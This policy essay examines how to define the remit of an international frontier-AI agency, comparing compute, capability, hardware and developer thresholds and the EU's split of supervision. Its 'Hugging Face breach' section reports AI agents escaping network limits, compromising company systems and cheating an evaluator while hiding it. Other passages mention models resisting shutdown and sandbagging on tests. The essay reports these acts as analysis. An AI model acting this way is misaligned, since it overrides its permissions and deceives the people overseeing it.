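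Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend training compute as the best available way to pick out models for scrutiny, because it correlates with what models can do and developers know the figure early. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) agree in a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*. They add that a company renting out computing power could confirm the figure without seeing how the model works. The two papers are not fully independent, since Heim contributed to both. Neither paper treats high training compute as proof that a model is dangerous. Erben and colleagues would use the threshold only to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which regulators would then examine more closely.

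Setting the threshold is partly a choice between two kinds of error. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a threshold at the frontier may leave out models that are already dangerous, while a lower, more cautious one may burden developers needlessly. A single threshold also suits some fields poorly. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a general threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, but a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

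The compute count is also open to dispute. Training runs often fail partway and restart from a saved copy, and developers try methods that they later abandon. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that if regulators leave out repeated and discarded work, developers could hide much of the process. Estimates by outsiders are rougher still. When a company publishes neither its parameter count nor its data, Epoch AI infers training compute from test scores, and in checks against known models its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would leave the example model between the two lines, but an error of a factor of five, near the top of Epoch AI's range, could put it on the wrong side of either.

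### How a compute line wears out

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year, because chips get cheaper and companies spend more on them. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. That was already more than the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues recommend. Third Way, a US think tank, counted only seven models as frontier in 2026.

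California's higher threshold will take longer to cover too many models, but it may still do so soon. The first known model above 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The forecast is uncertain, ranging for 2027 from 10 models if investment stalls to 80 if it booms. It also counts only notable models and treats all versions built on one training run as a single model, so an agency that had to review each version would have more to review. Belfield's estimate of five to twenty frontier runs a year would soon be too low for an agency that kept its threshold at 10²⁶.

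A training-compute threshold can also miss some of the most capable models. Until 2024, developers got most of their gains from larger training runs. In September of that year, OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before it answers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains that the same model does better on many tasks when it has more time to think. The threshold doesn't count this extra computing because it takes place after training. Caputo (2025) cites evidence that the era of ever-larger initial training runs is ending, and similarly concludes that rules that assume it will continue lose much of their force.

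OpenAI's smaller models show that training compute can be a poor guide to ability. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 came out. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's mini models probably fall below even the EU's threshold. In a dataset of model scores, it puts the training compute of GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, at 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That figure is speculative, but if it is right, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have excluded GPT-5.

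Developers can also train a small model on the output of a larger "teacher" model, a method called distillation. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes only 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a fifth of the EU's limit. If the teacher was the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, and regulators include its training, the total rises to about 3.8 × 10²⁵. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends counting the teacher but would exclude openly available resources. If that exclusion covers models that anyone can download, a developer could choose one as the teacher and stay under the limit.

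Better training methods have a similar effect, since they let a developer reach a given ability with fewer operations. A fixed threshold can therefore cover a growing number of ordinary large models while it misses efficient and capable ones.

Raising the threshold as the leading models improve creates a different gap. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. If an agency covered only the newest generation, an ability that justified testing in January could be available in a free model by August, and that model might fall outside the agency's remit. The delay may be different for biology. No agency can recall a model that people have already copied, so it would have to test open-weight models before release, including those no longer at the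 frontier.

### Testing what a model can do

Compute is only a stand-in for the ability to cause harm, so an alternative is to test for that ability. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed compute threshold. That report came from a Chinese-led group with contributors from several countries. A capability definition doesn't go out of date, but a company could not tell from it whether it had to notify an agency.

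Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) suggest measuring capability with a single score. Evaluators would give a model many standard tests and combine the results, using a statistical method to decide how much each test counts. A model that scored at least as high as a reference model would fall under the stricter rules. Experts would oversee the choice of tests and update the method every six months. The authority that enforced the rules would set the threshold by choosing the reference model.

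A limit based on a general capability score would cover a model that scored well on history and law but couldn't help anyone grow viruses. It could also miss a specialist biology model that scored badly on general knowledge. Tests for particular dangers are more accurate but expensive. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) would reserve the most expensive ones for models that pass a general capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk fields.

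A more basic difficulty is that developers can estimate compute before a training run starts, but nobody can test a model until it exists, and some dangers may arise during training. Test results also depend on the model's tools and permissions. A model that seems harmless in a chat window may be much more capable with a web browser, laboratory software and permission to act alone.

A capability rule also gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. If a positive result brings in the regulator, a company may run fewer tests or deliberately let its model do badly on them. Hobbhahn and colleagues include safeguards against deliberate underperformance. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more worried about tests that companies never run, because most of what the public knows about dangerous abilities currently comes from developers. They conclude that regulation should include finding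 such abilities, and that requiring proof of them before regulation can begin makes little sense.

### Tracking chips and data centers

A hardware rule would cover anyone with more than a certain amount of computing power. Chips and buildings are physical objects, so inspectors can count them before a training run begins, and a data center's owner can't remove them as easily as it can change an accounting method. Belfield's comparison with uranium enrichment depends on these features of hardware.

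The rule would also cover much computing unrelated to frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Much of the rest could be running services such as advertising and recommendations. An agency would have to find out what each large site was doing, which would mean examining many companies that train no frontier models.

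A limit based on the number of chips would go out of date too. Broadcom, which makes AI chips with Google, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI. The computing power it shipped doubled, because the newer chips were also more powerful.

Some hardware is never counted. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade statistics can differ for reasons other than smuggling, but a gap that large would matter to an agency whose remit depended on knowing where chips were. A hardware limit also offers poor protection against misuse of stolen or open-weight models, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

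### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would start by defining which companies are covered. Their sample wording for a US law defines a "covered frontier developer" as a company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development for general AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. A threshold based on computing power spending alone would also work.

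Some argue that many of the risks come from how a company operates rather than from its models. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method from theft by a foreign government, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to stop a dangerous release. Rules about models would not address these failures.

Dangers can also come from a combination of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with one model that can carry out long tasks alone but has no secret knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has it. Each might pass its own safety test, but the two could be dangerous together. Dozens of small models working in parallel create a similar problem, since each might be far below a compute threshold.

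A rule that applies to developers rather than individual models avoids the question of when a model is new. Companies constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to other software, so a rule that requires a report for each new model has to define how large a change makes a model new. Under a developer rule, a company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in anything it was building or running, with an extra report before a major decision.

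Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulating AI developers is more like supervising banks than approving medicines. Regulators in the United States supervise the bank itself because careless management can make a safe product risky overnight. A medicine stays much the same once it has left the factory, so they can approve it as a product.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that a company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to keep each one under the limit. US law already has ways to treat connected firms as one, and they expect such tricks to be obvious among the five to ten US companies at the frontier. This is convincing for the United States, but an international agency would have more trouble. It would depend on each country's courts and accounts, and a government could hide a project inside a defense ministry or a state-owned company.

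The other, more serious objection is that a rule for the biggest spenders would miss dangerous abilities if they spread to models well behind the frontier. The 6-to-7-month delay in cyber capability suggests this is already a practical problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They say that the leading companies would still need supervision, and that society would need to protect its critical infrastructure against models it could not control.

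Spending limits also go out of date. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that later rate, it would spend $1 billion in about nine days. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition would exclude the part spent on serving customers, but a $1 billion limit will probably still cover many more companies as costs rise. Even so, the leading companies change more slowly than the leading models, and a legislator can understand a company's budget more easily than its training methods.

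Revenue is easier to check than research spending but less closely related to danger. A startup could raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it sold anything, while a supermarket chain with a small AI department would have more than enough revenue to qualify. California combines a revenue threshold with a compute threshold, which excludes the supermarket, but the startup would still escape the heaviest duties.

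Joining two tests with "and" rather than "or" can greatly change which models a law covers. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) shows this with California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The May 2024 version covered models above 10²⁶ FLOP *or* models whose computing power should make them perform as well as a 2024 model of that size, so it would have continued to cover efficient new models. The final version covered models above 10²⁶ FLOP *and* $100 million in training costs, so it would have stopped covering large models once their training costs fell below that threshold.

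### Who may move the line

All these rules need regular revision, and whoever revises them can change the agency's mandate. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on California's plans, warns that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete. Bullock and colleagues explain that in US law, an agency can update a definition faster than a legislature and usually knows more about the subject, but a statutory definition has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court.

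Under California's SB 53, the state's technology department must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10²⁵ threshold itself through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The Commission can also put a particular model that falls below the threshold in the stricter category, based on factors such as its training data and number of users.

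The power to update a threshold doesn't ensure that anyone will use it. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to argue that their model did not belong in the category. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Yet in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months. The unit that evaluates these models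 had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

An international treaty would be slower still if every change needed ratification. The ICAO amendment on shooting at civil aircraft took 14 years to come into force. Epoch AI's main forecast assumes that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold each year. At that rate, a threshold set at the frontier would be about a hundred times too low after three years.

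Letting the agency set its own limits would avoid the delay but could gradually turn a narrow agency into a broad one. The EU has already considered a criterion that would have this effect. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model, because a bias that hardly matters in a rarely used model may matter a great deal in a popular one. As CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* notes, this could subject more companies to regulation and require regulators to become experts on bias and misinformation. That may suit the EU, which has a broad mandate, but an agency for catastrophic risk that used the same criterion would start to duplicate the work of human rights bodies.

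A regulator can also operate without defining which models it covers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a US advocacy group, reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. Unwritten criteria never go out of date, but developers can't know in advance whether they apply. Other governments also can't check whether the regulator treats companies equally, so few countries would accept this approach from an international agency.

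An AI treaty could borrow a compromise from the IAEA's Statute, which lists the nuclear materials that most concern the agency, such as plutonium-239 and enriched uranium, and lets the Board of Governors, on which member states sit, add only other fissionable materials. The treaty could similarly name the dangers the agency exists to prevent and let a board of member states adjust the threshold. Changing the threshold would not let the board add a new kind of harm, such as discrimination, which would require an amendment. The board would not be neutral, since countries with AI companies would have a reason to prefer a high threshold, as France and Germany did.

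The developer rule would do the most of the four to keep the agency's remit small. It gives the agency a short list of companives to publish and update each year, and the list would not grow every time a company released another version of a model. Compute would be more useful for spotting new companies, because a company has to plan a very large training run before it has a product or revenue. Capability tests could then determine how much scrutiny each model on the list received, and chip records could help the agency find undeclared projects.

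This combination would still miss a small developer whose modest training run produced a model dangerous in one field, such as biology. The board could have the power to add such a developer by name if tests had shown one of the dangers listed in the treaty. If it had to use that power often, the short list would no longer show where the danger was.

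## Whether catastrophic risk stays within those limits

Even if states drew the agency's limits perfectly, it would control only some of the causes of a catastrophe. It would deal with models and their developers, but whether a pandemic or a failed power grid becomes a catastrophe also depends on laboratories, software companies, hospitals and armies.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares six kinds of risk. In three of them (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and sudden loss of control), a single agent can cause the harm, and the harm follows fairly directly from what the AI can do. Testing a model before release should help most with these. Gradual loss of control involves many AI systems whose effects combine in unpredictable ways, and geopolitical harm comes from the race between countries to build AI. The ratings are qualitative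 and, by the paper's own account, subjective. The paper concludes that an upstream focus is necessary but insufficient, because many of the risks lie outside developers' control.

The table divides the work for four sources of risk.

| Source of risk | What a frontier agency could do | What others would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Test whether models help people make them, and check developers' safeguards | Control materials, inspect plants, detect and treat outbreaks |
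| Cyberattack | Test models' hacking skills and warn defenders early | Repair software, protect hospitals and power grids, prosecute attackers |
| Loss of control | Test whether models deceive people or resist shutdown, and set rules for containing them | Limit what AI may do in banks, networks and factories, and be ready to disconnect it |
| Military AI | Test civilian models that armies might adapt | Keep commanders in control, review weapons, negotiate arms limits |

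### Biological and chemical weapons

Successful biological attacks are very rare. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, few people want to commit terrorism, and those who do seldom have the expertise and resources to make a biological weapon. Dario Amodei of Anthropic fears that powerful AI could supply the missing expertise. A narrow agency is well suited to this danger because AI adds knowledge, and testers can measure how much a model provides by comparing how well novices plan laboratory work with and without it.

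Harvard's Belfer Center suggests that the US government define safety outcomes and license private auditors to enforce biosecurity safeguards in frontier models. An international agency could define those outcomes for all its members and check the auditors' work.

An attacker with good instructions would still have to obtain materials, make the weapon and release it. Companies that manufacture DNA can refuse suspicious orders, and WHO can help countries detect an outbreak and coordinate their response. The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own organization in The Hague, whose inspectors visit chemical plants, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate.

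An AI agency that found a model helping people make nerve gas could therefore alert an organization with trained staff and laboratories. If the model helped people make a virus into a weapon, no standing body would have inspectors to send to a suspected weapons laboratory. Member states might ask the AI agency to fill that gap, which would extend its work from testing models to inspecting biology laboratories.

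### Cyberattacks

A cyberattack needs no laboratory or rare materials, so there are fewer physical obstacles to causing harm with a capable model. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) consider cyberattacks an urgent risk because AI agents can carry them out on their own. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to complete multi-step tasks with little human supervision. Kapoor and Narayanan think it plausible, but not certain, that such agents could give attackers an advantage over defenders.

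An agency could test how well a model finds and exploits weaknesses in software, then delay its release while defenders repair the software. But defenders might have only about half a year before anyone could download an open-weight model with similar abilities.

Defenders also need these models, because a model that can help an attacker break into a hospital's network can help the hospital find the weakness first. The agency might therefore give some defenders early access. National cyber authorities would be better at choosing them, since they know which power companies and hospitals are most exposed. But there is no global cyber agency comparable to WHO, so the AI agency would have to work with dozens of national authorities as well as the software companies.

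Tests also can't separate the ability to cause a catastrophe by hacking from the ability to commit ordinary cybercrime, because a model that can shut down a regional power grid can probably also lock a dentist's files for ransom. So the agency would have to test for hacking ability in general, and leave most AI-assisted hacking crimes to the police.

### Loss of control

The UN's scientific panel on AI, a group of 40 independent experts, reported in July 2026 that reliable methods for keeping highly autonomous AI under control are lacking. According to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw, the panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions and noted that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. Experts disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk, according to Britain's House of Lords Library.

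This is the danger most plausibly suited to a frontier agency, because managing it takes expertise in models and training, and no other international body has the task. But the agency could not manage it alone. An AI agent is a model plus its tools and permissions, and the company that uses it often chooses the permissions. For example, a bank may decide whether an agent can make payments without approval, which affects how much damage a failure could do.

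Agents from different developers will also interact with one another. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that large numbers of interacting agents may behave in ways that are hard to predict and control. An agency that tested each model separately could miss such behavior. Banking, energy and telecommunications regulators would need to set their own limits on agents, and somebody would need the authority to disconnect those agents.

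### Military AI

A narrow agency could do least about military AI, which most of the relevant institutions and proposals exclude. Trager and colleagues leave it out of their certification scheme, the World Internet Conference set it aside in its report on frontier AI, and the UN's scientific panel may report only on the non-military domain.

Governments have practical reasons to exclude military AI. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told the news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that AI was unlikely to get a body like the IAEA. He said that advanced work may be secret, many civilian products also have military uses, and AI can be part of a huge number of systems. He also cited the Pentagon's position as an obstacle. A treaty that excluded military AI would avoid the hardest inspections and so have a better chance of adoption.

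The agency could still do some useful work despite the exclusion. When a company sells the same model to hospitals and armies, a civilian test would reveal some faults that matter to both. But an army might remove the model's safeguards or train it further on secret data, and the agency would never see the result. The agency would also have no oversight of a model trained entirely inside a defense ministry.

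That would leave defense ministries to prevent some of the worst outcomes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control could decrease so subtly that nobody notices until people have ceded authority. Officers might check every target a model suggests at first, then approve each one in seconds after months without an obvious mistake. Testing the model would not detect this change, because the change would be in the officers' behavior. Agreements between rival powers would be more useful against a war that began with an AI race.

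### Catastrophes that build up slowly

A more fundamental objection to a narrow agency is that some catastrophes might not originate in a dangerous model. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts the usually discussed "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine, with an "accumulative" one. In the second, many smaller harms weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

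In Kasirzadeh's main scenario, AI has already spread manipulation, made computer systems less secure, expanded surveillance, destabilized the economy and eroded people's rights. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, disinformation makes people distrust official instructions, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A narrow agency might prevent the cyberattack, but it would have no mandate to deal with most of the earlier damage that made the attack so deadly. Another shock could still cause a society that fragile to collapse.

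*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a path to catastrophe that requires no attack. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both depend on human work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and payments for labor about 60 percent. A government that depends on workers' taxes has reason to keep those workers healthy, educated and reasonably content.

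If AI does most of the work, that reason weakens. Companies that insist on human decisions lose business to those that don't. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI profits, much as some oil states depend on oil revenue and pay less attention to their citizens. People could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions could make matters worse instead of correcting one another, even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying. If the state responds by paying everyone an income, people depend on the state instead of employers, and the state no longer needs their taxes.

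An agency could test all those models, correctly find each one safe, and still fail to prevent the catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues suggest remedies such as taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and making democratic processes faster and more representative. A technical agency would never receive such powers. Kulveit and colleagues also don't think these steps would be enough, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

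*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests how institutions might begin to drift from human values through ordinary chatbot use. Before people compete with autonomous AI, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want. This mechanism is plausible, but it isn't evidence that institutions have already begun to drift.

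Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts are too mechanical because they include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out the opposition that would slow it. People interpret what is happening to them, organize, and demand new laws. A society that slid toward disaster without serious resistance would be historically unusual.

This is a good objection to treating disempowerment as inevitable, but only partly reassuring. Jedlička expects that resistance could cause major social conflict, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives. Kulveit and colleagues also give a reason why resistance might become less effective. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and a state with automated police can more easily ignore protesters. Jedlička's criticism is therefore most convincing for the early stages, while people still have leverage.

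Delegating work to AI is different from losing the power to take it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) limits the existential concern to cases in which people permanently lose the means to change such arrangements. Courts, elections and the practical ability to replace an AI system are therefore especially important, but protecting them is mainly the job of national constitutions and governments.

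A broad agency would not necessarily do better. It would need authority over taxes, employment and elections to stop gradual disempowerment directly, and states would be even less likely to grant that than the power to license medical software. Kasirzadeh still recommends centralized control of advanced AI development to address sudden catastrophes. To address accumulative ones, she recommends a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share data. A narrow agency fits the first part of that plan, but its founding treaty should not describe it as covering all catastrophic risk from frontier AI.

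### Defenses away from the model

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the narrow agency for a different reason, arguing in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the best defenses against misuse are downstream of the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is a salesperson or a thief, while an email filter can check the sender and the link. Their general approach to catastrophic risk is resilience, or strengthening society to withstand attacks and accidents.

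Their follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), calls nonproliferation "brittle" because it relies on a single chokepoint. If one dangerous model escapes the controls, every unprepared hospital is exposed. Resilience spreads defenses across society, so no single failure defeats all of them. The argument becomes stronger as training gets cheaper, because an agency would have to watch more developers, including smaller ones.

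This is convincing for fraud and much of cybersecurity, but less so for a new pathogen, because a software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, while a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. Downstream defenses also take time to build. Narayanan and Kapoor think there will be time because they expect advanced AI to spread slowly. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that expectation. If AI spreads much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, even a few months' delay upstream could be valuable.

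The two approaches can also support each other. Tests of a new model can show hospitals and software companies which attacks to prepare for. A narrow agency would therefore be more useful if it shared its test results with defenders than if it only approved or blocked releases.

Narayanan and Kapoor still prefer defenses against specific risks, but in September 2026 they acknowledged that in their original essay they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They were responding to incidents that took place before there was any downstream use to defend.

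### The Hugging Face breach

The best-known of these incidents involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data online. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests escaped the limits on their network access and compromised parts of both companies' systems. The agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No person directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a web page from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on its September brief about the breach. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

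In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the panel defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that three conditions had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel found neglect of basic cybersecurity in OpenAI's case, but was more worried that training could lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they did. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

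The breach raised questions for several kinds of institution.

| Question | What a narrow agency could do | Who else would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the agents act against their instructions? | Compare training and test records from several developers | Independent researchers |
| How securely must developers contain models during tests? | Set a minimum standard and check it | National regulators |
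| Have other developers seen similar behavior? | Collect confidential reports | The developers |
| When must a company warn those affected? | Receive a copy of the warning | Lawmakers and cyber authorities |
| How should the damaged systems be repaired? | Explain what the agents were capable of | The two companies and cyber authorities |
| Did anyone break the law, and who should pay? | Provide technical evidence | Prosecutors and courts |

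A narrow agency could have contributed a lot, but only with the right powers. The agents acted during training and testing, so an agency that examined models just before release would have been too late. The breach also caused far less than catastrophic harm, so it would have fallen within the agency's mandate only if that mandate covered near misses as well as mass casualties.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject the panel's emphasis on misaligned agents. They argue that OpenAI gave the system a fixed goal, few legitimate ways to reach it and weak limits, and that the system did what it was built to do. They think corporate liability is already a sufficient basis for action, without invoking a disputed catastrophe. If they are right, most of the answers should come from courts and legislators.

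The panel also considered liability, but pointed out that courts may struggle to establish what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care, and that the losses could exceed what a single company can pay. That last problem matters most for a catastrophe, because a bankrupt developer can't compensate the victims of a pandemic. Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They think known controls would have prevented this breach, but warn that controlling more capable agents is still an unsolved problem. Companies could therefore be liable for failures they don't yet fully know how to prevent.

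The case is weaker evidence that the agency must be international. Both companies are based in the United States, so one government could have set the rules for both. The panel argues that such failures can cross borders, and that no single organization or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. This supports pooling reports more clearly than it supports international inspections. The panel reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity but did not recommend any of them.

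### Handing work to other bodies

Because so much of the work belongs to other bodies, a narrow agency would need rules for referring it to them. The simplest rule is that the agency is responsible for models and other bodies for how they are used. This would work well for the model that misreads scans, which the agency would investigate while health regulators decided whether hospitals could keep using it.

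Responsibility for agents is harder to divide this way. Suppose a hospital's agent deletes patient records. The developer's model may have failed to follow an instruction, a software supplier may have connected it to the wrong database, and the hospital may have given it permission to delete files. The World Internet Conference recommends dividing responsibility according to each party's actual control over models, interfaces, permissions and applications. That would be fairer than dividing it between models and uses, but regulators would have to investigate to determine which agency should handle the case. Companies that retrain a downloaded model would also be hard to classify, because they are both users and developers.

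Formal agreements between bodies could settle some of this in advance. In 1959 the IAEA and WHO agreed to consult each other before starting work in which the other might have a substantial interest. Critics have long complained that this gave the IAEA, which also promotes nuclear energy, too much influence over WHO's work on radiation and health. WHO denies it. An AI agency's agreement with WHO could raise the same suspicion, particularly if AI companies strongly influenced the agency. A duty to consult would be safer if it had a deadline and neither body could veto the other's work.

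A duty to share findings would probably be the most valuable of these arrangements, and current practice is weak. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies still decide what to report, when and how after an AI system escapes its limits. The OECD's policy site, which carries *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, hosts a monitor of AI incidents and a framework for developers to report on their safety measures, but participation is voluntary. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

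Making reports compulsory would not guarantee that they were submitted. Even in aviation, national agencies have not published enough accident reports to produce useful safety recommendations, according to safety advocates in Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026). AI developers would have further reasons to withhold information, since a candid report could help a competitor or a plaintiff. Some findings are also dangerous to circulate. A DNA manufacturer needs to know which orders to check, but a full account of how a model helped design a virus might help the next attacker. The agency would have to write different versions for different recipients, some of whom would suspect it of withholding too much.

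Bodies would still sometimes disagree. For example, the agency might find a model deceiving its operators and want it shut down worldwide, while WHO warns that thousands of hospitals depend on it. A treaty could name a lead body for each kind of emergency and let it impose temporary measures. These might expire after thirty days unless a joint committee of the affected bodies renewed them. The hospitals would then have time to change systems.

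The committee could easily deadlock because WHO answers to nearly every country, while the AI agency might have only twenty members, including the countries whose companies built the model. Asking the International Court of Justice would be far too slow, since it took nearly three years to decline to answer WHO's question about nuclear weapons. A government could also end the discussion by declaring the system military.

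Gradual disempowerment would be the hardest danger for one body to hand over to another. All these rules begin with a test result or an incident, and a slow transfer of decisions from people to AI might never produce either. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking figures such as AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes. The agency could add what it knows about how independently models can work, and labor, finance and human rights bodies could supply the rest. States would need to make somebody responsible for reading all the figures together.

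## How the EU, the UK, the US and China have divided the work

International bodies have barely begun to divide responsibility for AI among themselves, but governments have had to decide who oversees general-purpose models within their own borders. They already had regulators for medicines, banks and workplaces when the models arrived. The European Union has passed the most detailed law on how to divide the work.

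### The European Union's two levels

The EU AI Act divides supervision between the EU and its member states. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, alone supervises the developers of general-purpose models. The Act's preamble justifies this as the best use of expertise that the EU has in one place. National authorities in the 27 member states supervise most of the products and services that use AI, often through a regulator that already knows the sector. The Act does not cover military AI.

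The AI Office has a much wider remit than a narrow agency would. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as well as harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The EU therefore began with something close to the intermediate option, in which one body is responsible for all general-purpose models but leaves most uses to others.

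In July 2026 EU lawmakers gave the AI Office more responsibility for products built on AI models. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes the Office solely responsible for an AI product when the same company or corporate group made both the product and its underlying model. The Office also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The European Commission wanted the change so that developers would face less fragmented oversight.

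Lawmakers left several sensitive fields to national authorities rather than the AI Office. These authorities still supervise AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, and AI for critical infrastructure and the courts. They also supervise many of the systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide. According to the amendment's preamble, responsibility should stay with national authorities particularly where a sector already has its own supervision.

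Suppose the developer in the earlier example sells its own program for ranking job applicants. The AI Office would supervise the developer, and a national authority would supervise the supermarket chain that uses the program. If an independent software company built a nearly identical program on the same model, the national authority would supervise that company too. National authorities would supervise a program for reading scans, no matter who made it.

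This boundary depends on ownership, so a company can easily find out which authority supervises it. But the boundary has little to do with risk. Two hiring programs that make the same mistakes could have different supervisors, who might interpret the law differently.

The amendment addresses some of these problems. A national authority that suspects a violation in the AI Office's area can ask the Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will and, if not, why. The Office must also warn a national authority before banning a product from that country's market, and promptly pass on reports of serious incidents. If a company obstructs an inspection, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. A frontier agency would need similar arrangements with WHO or the ILO.

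### Enforcement since August 2026

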